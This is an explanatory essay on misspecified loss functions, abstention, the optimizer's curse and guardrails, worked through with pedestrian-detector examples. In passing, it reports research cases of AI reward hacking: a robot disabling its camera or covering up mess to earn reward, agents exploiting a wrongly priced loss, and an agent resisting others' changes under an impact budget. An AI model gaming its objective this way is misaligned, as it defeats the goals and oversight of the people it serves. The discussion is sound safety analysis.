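*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can abstain when a situation is unfamiliar. Unlike in much earlier work, the agent cannot ask a human mentor for help. In each round, it observes an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it has already learned. Committing can earn at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit.

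An input's distance from a central point measures how unfamiliar it is, and the policy earns a positive reward at that point. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar inputs have similar outcomes. Liaw and Plaut measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses by not making the best choice in every round. They want the average regret per round to approach 0 as the number of rounds T grows.

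If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round provably has infinite expected regret. Many standard learning algorithms start by trying every action, so they would be unsafe here.

The other result is that no agent can guarantee that its average regret approaches 0 if every input lies at distance T. For example, let T be 1,000 and L be 1. If committing earns 1 in every round, an agent that always abstains loses 1,000. If committing loses 999 each time, a single attempt to find out loses nearly as much. The agent can't learn which case it is in by abstaining.

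Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut propose an algorithm that always abstains beyond a distance of ln T. Within that distance, it divides the inputs into small regions and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. It therefore learns from mistakes, but only where the smoothness assumption limits how costly they can be. For independent inputs from any fixed distribution, its expected regret is at most of the order of

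(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where n is the number of features that describe an input and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The average regret per round does approach 0, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose there are two features, a million rounds and no inputs beyond the limit, L + σ² equals 1, and the bound has no further constant factor. It then gives an average regret of about 83 per round. Always abstaining can't lose more than 1 per round. The bound falls below 1 only after about 10²⁰ rounds, and a camera image has far more than two features. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem gives little assurance for a system like a car.

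Abstention has an advantage over weighing specific world hypotheses because it needs no list of possible dangers. But the agent needs to know L and σ, and the true reward function has to be as smooth as L implies. The space of possible reward functions can therefore exclude the true one. For example, black ice can look almost the same as a wet road, so an agent that is used to wet roads and judges familiarity by appearance would not abstain.

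The agent also needs a safe way to abstain. In their 2026 predictor paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a car that stops on a motorway because it doesn't recognise something may cause a collision.

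## What goes wrong when the loss function is inaccurate

If the loss function weights harms incorrectly, training selects the wrong model, even with a complete hypothesis space and unlimited data. A short proof shows that small errors in the loss do little damage. However, engineers often don't know how severe a harm is to within a factor of ten, in which case the proof guarantees almost nothing.

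### A bound for small errors

Let L be the true property loss and L̂ the engineers' estimate of it. Suppose that L̂ is never wrong by more than e, for any model hypothesis and any consequence, and that the probabilities of the consequences are correct. Expected risk is an average of the loss, so the estimated risk R̂(h) of each model is also within e of its true risk R(h). Let ĥ be the model with the lowest estimated risk and h* the one with the lowest true risk. Then

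R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + e ≤ R̂(h*) + e ≤ R(h*) + 2e

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within e of the truth. The middle step holds because no model has a lower estimated risk than the chosen model, ĥ. The chosen model therefore has at most 2e more expected risk than the best one. The worst case occurs when the estimate is too low by e for the chosen model and too high by e for the best one.

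Suppose engineers assign a loss of 100 units to a missed pedestrian when the true loss is 1,000. Then e is 900, and the bound allows an extra risk of 1,800 units per encounter. Detector A's true risk is only about 0.11, so the bound is useless. Engineers can tighten it by multiplying each error in the loss by the probability of the consequence. Misses are rare, so A's estimated risk is only 0.09 too low, but that is still most of its true risk.

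For severities, it is more useful to measure errors as factors than as amounts. If every loss is too low by the same factor, the ranking of the models doesn't change. If each loss is within a factor k of its true value, in either direction, the same three steps show that the chosen model has at most k² times the lowest possible risk, or nine times when k = 3.

### Detector C

Assigning the wrong loss to an error can reverse the choice of detector. For example, a third detector, C, misses slightly more pedestrians than A but never stops the car needlessly.

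| Per 100,000 encounters | Detector A | Detector C |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 10 | 12 |
| Needless stops | 990 | 0 |
| Harm if a miss costs 100 | 1,990 | 1,200 |
| Harm if a miss costs 1,000 | 10,990 | 12,000 |

Engineers who weight a missed pedestrian 100 times as heavily as a needless stop choose C, but at the true weight of 1,000, A is better. Compared with C, A avoids two misses but makes 990 more needless stops, so the ranking changes at a weight of 495. An inaccurate weight is much less likely to change the choice between A and B, because that ranking changes at about 6.6, far below any plausible weight for a missed pedestrian.

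Wrongly choosing C can do much more harm than wrongly choosing A. Wrongly choosing A adds at most 990 units of harm per 100,000 encounters, even if misses do no harm. Wrongly choosing C adds 1,010 units if a miss does 1,000 units of harm, and 19,010 if it does 10,000. With these two detectors, engineers who are unsure how much harm a miss does have a reason to overestimate it rather than underestimate it.

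Engineers are more likely to set the loss for a miss too low. In the earlier calculation, one miss in 20 led to a collision, which did 20,000 units of harm on average. Suppose that 98% of collisions do 2,000 units each, and that the other 2% kill somebody and do 902,000 each. The average is still 20,000. A record of 30 collisions has a 55% chance of containing no deaths. Engineers with such a record would estimate the average harm of a collision at 2,000 and the loss for a miss at 100, and would choose C. If the record contained one death, they would estimate the loss for a miss at 1,600. No record of 30 collisions gives an estimate near the correct value of 1,000, because fatal collisions account for 90% of the harm but only 2% of collisions.

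### Selection favours underestimated harm

Even when engineers are as likely to overestimate harm as to underestimate it, they will tend to select a model whose harm they underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. If a decision-maker estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, because errors that raise an option's estimate also make it more likely to be picked.

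Suppose three detectors all have a true risk of 0.10, and independent tests estimate each risk with a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the three estimates will be about 0.083 on average, or 0.85 standard errors too low. With 16 equally good detectors, the lowest estimate will be about 1.77 standard errors too low on average. Real differences between the options reduce the effect only gradually. When the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors. The 2006 paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

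Errors in a loss function are usually not independent in this way, because all the detectors share the same penalty for a miss. If that penalty is too low, selection favours models that make more of their errors as misses. With a penalty of 100, the engineers underestimate A's harm by 82% and C's by 90%, since all of C's errors are misses. Training compares far more than two candidates. The algorithm keeps making small parameter changes that replace several needless stops with one miss, because each such change lowers the loss.

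*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect of selection in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four revisions of its instructions. Hu and Tang scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They reused the same questions in every round, as most such systems do, and checked the results on 600 other questions.

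With 16 questions for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most proposals after the first round were harmful. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including a Bayesian rule and a rule that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions. Neither did better over whole runs than keeping the highest score.

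Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This works for accuracy because every question provides information about it. But 64 new cases would almost certainly include no examples of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose the engineers in the three-detector example know from experience that the risks of such detectors average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An estimate with a standard error of 0.02 then gets a weight of 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²), or 20%, and a measured risk of 0.083 becomes 0.097. If all the estimates are equally precise, this changes the expected risks but not their ranking, though it can reverse the order when a little-tested detector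 looks slightly better than a well-tested one. Other corrections exist, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that the best one depends on how far apart the options are. None of these methods can detect that everyone has used the same wrong price.

### Consequences that the loss leaves out

A loss function can also omit a consequence, which has the same effect as setting its severity to 0. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats wrong objectives as a separate class of accident, because they lead to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Its other classes cover objectives that take too many resources to evaluate often, and correct objectives combined with poor data or models that aren't expressive enough.

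Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, since going around would take longer and the objective gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real office contains too many breakable things to list. They point out that even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption if the objective doesn't penalize the disruption.

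An objective can also have a loophole. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by disabling its camera or covering the mess up. Similarly, if a company calculates its cars' loss from the collisions their sensors record, a software update that makes the sensors less sensitive to light impacts will make the cars appear safer.

More powerful optimisation makes such errors worse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Improving an approximate objective at first also improves the thing it approximates, but beyond some point further optimisation makes that thing worse. A stronger learner will find a model that exploits a wrongly assigned loss, even where a weak learner might never find one. The bound of 2e limits this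 damage however strong the learner is, but only if e is small for every consequence, including those nobody has thought of.

### A wrong loss combined with wrong probabilities

If a detector's probabilities are correct, engineers can fix a wrong loss without retraining the detector, by changing the probability threshold at which the car brakes. When they correct the loss for a miss from 100 to 1,000, the threshold falls from 1/101 to 1/1,001, and the car makes the best decisions its information allows.

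This repair can fail if no model in the hypothesis space gives the right probabilities. Suppose a car encounters 10,000 dim shapes, of which 100 are pedestrians. Its detector is so small that it can use movement or height to recognise the pedestrians, but not both.

| | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Moving shapes | 80 | 20 |
| Still shapes | 20 | 9,880 |
| Tall shapes | 100 | 900 |
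| Short shapes | 0 | 9,000 |

If all errors count equally, training selects movement as the feature the detector uses. The car brakes for moving shapes and makes 40 errors, whereas a detector that uses height makes at least 100 errors, a minimum it reaches by never braking. If the engineers later decide that a miss counts as 1,000 units of harm, the movement detector's total harm is 20,020 units. Moving its threshold reduces the harm to 9,900, but makes the car brake for every shape. If they retrain with the new loss, training selects height instead, the car brakes only for tall shapes, and the harm falls to 900.

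No threshold could achieve this with the first detector, because it had discarded the information about height. With an incomplete space, the loss therefore affects both what a model learns and how a car acts on it, so an early mistake about severity is hard to correct.

The same problem arises when a system can only approximate its beliefs. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the example of a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The operator can shut it down at a moderate cost or keep it running and risk a meltdown. The correct temperature distribution has a large peak in the safe range and a small one near the critical value, but the software can only represent a single bell curve.

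In an invented example, the large peak contains 95% of the probability and is centred on 300 degrees, while the small one contains 5% and is centred on 360. Each has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A meltdown occurs above 350 degrees, and shutting down has a loss of 1 unit.

| Description of the temperature | Chance of a meltdown | Expected loss from running if a meltdown costs 1,000 | If it costs 10,000 |
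|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 4.9% | 49 | 490 |
| Bell curve fitted to the large peak | below 10⁻²² | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Bell curve with the correct mean and spread | 0.039% | 0.39 | 3.9 |

The operator should shut the plant down, but with either bell curve and a meltdown loss of 1,000, the software would recommend running it. Raising that loss tenfold corrects the recommendation for one curve but not for the other, because the other curve leaves out the danger entirely.

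Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose choosing the approximation by the decisions it leads to. A bell curve that describes the temperature badly is acceptable if it leads the operator to shut the plant down. Finding the ideal curve would require the correct distribution, so their algorithm alternates between two steps. It fits an approximation to the beliefs, giving more weight to possibilities in which the current decisions have a low loss, and then chooses the best decisions under that approximation. If the loss changes, the algorithm must refit the approximation.

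On 100 artificial classification datasets with 15 training examples each, the loss-aware method gave a small improvement over a standard approximation that ignores the loss, when the loss weighted the two kinds of error unequally. In one setting, the excess risk fell from 0.0099 to 0.0084, on a scale from 0 for the best possible decisions to 1 for the worst. A more accurate approximation, which also ignored the loss, had an excess risk of 0.0011. When one error was weighted about 20 times as heavily as the other, the excess risk was 0.19 for both the loss-aware method and the standard approximation, and 0.003 for the more accurate one. In these experiments, more accurate probabilities reduced the risk far more than taking the loss into account did.

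Retraining the whole model may also be unnecessary. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to correct a trained network's predictions so that they lead to better decisions under a given loss, whatever method produced them. The method still requires a new fit for each loss, and it can't recover information, such as height in the example above, that the network's predictions no longer contain.

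Selection makes the combination of the two defects harder to notice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still estimated a gain of around 60%. It trains a model to predict who would find work where, uses the model to choose the assignments, and then estimates the benefit from predictions of the same kind.

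A common safeguard is to split the data, so that one model chooses the assignments and another evaluates them. This removes errors due to chance. But if both models have the same systematic bias, the first chooses assignments that it overestimates, and the second overestimates them too. Engineers would have this problem if they trained a detector with one estimate of severity and then checked it with another based on the same assumptions.

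Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating decisions on real outcomes from randomised assignments. This requires no model of what would have happened otherwise, but the estimates can be very imprecise when there are many possible decisions. Their simulation doesn't imply that real programmes have no benefit. One team that had reported gains from refugee matching has since used a model-free method to establish them.

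### Ranges of severities

Instead of a single loss value, engineers can use a range they consider plausible, such as 200 to 2,000 times the loss for a needless stop. A ranks above B throughout that range. The ranking of A and C changes at 495 times, so to choose between them, engineers only need to find out whether the value is above or below that figure.

A team that has to decide at once can use the average loss for a miss. Expected risk is linear in the loss assigned to each outcome, so a miss that is equally likely to have a loss of 100 or 1,000 affects the ranking in the same way as one with a loss of 550, and A ranks first. The team can also compare the most extra harm each choice could cause. If the loss for a miss is between 200 and 2,000, choosing A adds at most 590 units of harm per 100,000 encounters compared with C, while choosing C adds up to 3,010 compared with A.

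The second method depends heavily on the highest severities in its range, where evidence is weakest. Anyone who persuades the engineers to consider a higher maximum can change the result. The method also offers no protection against a consequence that the loss omits.

### Constraints and the prices they imply

Engineers who don't want to price a missed pedestrian can set a limit on misses and minimise needless stops within it. With a limit of 11 misses per 100,000 encounters, they have to choose A. With a limit of 12, they choose C. The usual way to train under such a limit is to minimise

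S(h) + λ × (M(h) − m)

where S(h) is the number of needless stops, M(h) the number of misses and m the limit. The training algorithm raises the multiplier λ while there are too many misses and lowers it when there are fewer than the limit allows. In this formula, λ has exactly the role of a price for each miss.

If a company fits half its cars with A and the other half with C, the fleet averages 11 misses and 495 needless stops per 100,000 encounters. Lowering the limit on misses from 12 to 11 therefore adds 495 needless stops, and lowering it from 11 to 10 adds another 495, so λ, the number of needless stops added per miss avoided, is 495. Suppose the next best detector misses nine pedestrians and causes 6,000 needless stops. Lowering the limit from 10 to 9 then raises λ to 5,010, perhaps without anyone noticing.

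A constraint limits the number of misses and lets the penalty per miss vary, whereas a weight fixes only the penalty. Constraints make sense when a law or public commitment sets the limit, and they prevent large gains in convenience from outweighing additional misses. However, engineers must be able to test whether a detector meets the constraint. They would need about 2.2 million encounters with each detector for a difference between 10 and 12 misses per 100,000 to equal two standard errors.

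For harms that nobody has listed, Amodei and colleagues consider giving an agent a budget for its total impact on its surroundings. Impact is hard to define. If it includes every difference from the starting state, the agent will also try to stop other people from changing things. Designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but stopping suddenly can be dangerous, for instance when the agent is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also suggest making the agent uncertain about its objective and letting it assume that unplanned changes are more likely to be bad than good.

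### Uncertainty about what the specification means

A safety requirement written in ordinary language can be read in several ways, but a precise loss function captures only one of them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail for another AI, it would identify the plausible interpretations of a safety specification, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is too high.

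Suppose the specification is "do not endanger pedestrians". It may forbid only collisions, or it may also forbid passing close to people at speed. A car is about to pass at speed 80 centimetres from a pedestrian, with a 0.1% chance of a collision. If the stricter reading has a probability of 30%, the average probability of a violation is about 30%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action. If the stricter reading has a probability of 2%, the average is about 2.1%, and the guardrail would allow it.

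The paper also describes a more cautious rule, which blocks an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation. Its result in the second case depends on whether 2% counts as plausible. As with world hypotheses, the method can't protect against a violation if the intended meaning is missing from the list. The method also estimates the probability of a violation, not the harm, so engineers still have to decide whether passing too close is as bad as a collision. The paper proposes a research plan and reports no tests of the guardrail.

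Bengio and colleagues also argue for keeping severity out of the predictor. They observe that a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goals, whereas one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference. Separating the two also lets engineers correct a severity estimate later by moving a threshold. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues disagree when it comes to approximate methods, which they think should take the loss into account from the start. Separation is the better design if the probabilities are accurate in the cases that matter for a decision, but in the example with movement and height, separation would have caused 9,000 units of harm.

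### Whether unlike harms can share one scale

None of these methods settles whether a death, a loss of privacy and a delayed journey can be measured on a single scale. One argument for a single scale is that anyone who chooses between such harms already implies how much of one they would accept to avoid another. A company that prefers A to C, for example, accepts at least 495 needless stops to avoid one miss. If it refuses to accept 50 needless stops to avoid a miss on country roads, it could reduce both misses and needless stops by changing the two policies. Stating the trade-off explicitly exposes such inconsistencies and lets outsiders challenge the chosen values. This supports Majumdar and Pavone's proposal to measure costs in money.

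Srivastava disagrees. The R-BED method records consequences in 12 categories, including physical safety, privacy, dignity and environmental damage, and doesn't convert non-monetary harms into money so they can be added to financial losses. If a category contains an absolute prohibition, no business benefit can compensate for breaking it. A single total would also hide who suffers the harm. Two systems can have the same total even though one delays a million passengers by a minute and the other injures a bystander who never agreed to take part.

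People may have good reasons to apply different prices in different situations, which weakens the argument from implied prices. For example, they may accept more danger for passengers who chose to travel than for children near a school. The objection to a single scale also has a weakness, because separate categories give a clear answer only when one option is at least as good as the other in every category. This isn't true of either A or C, and with 12 categories it will rarely be true of any option.

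A training algorithm needs one number to minimise, and even a constraint enters the calculation through a multiplier, so every trained model reflects some exchange rate between harms. But the people deciding whether to deploy a model can look at deaths, injuries and delays separately, and reject a model even if it has the lowest total loss.
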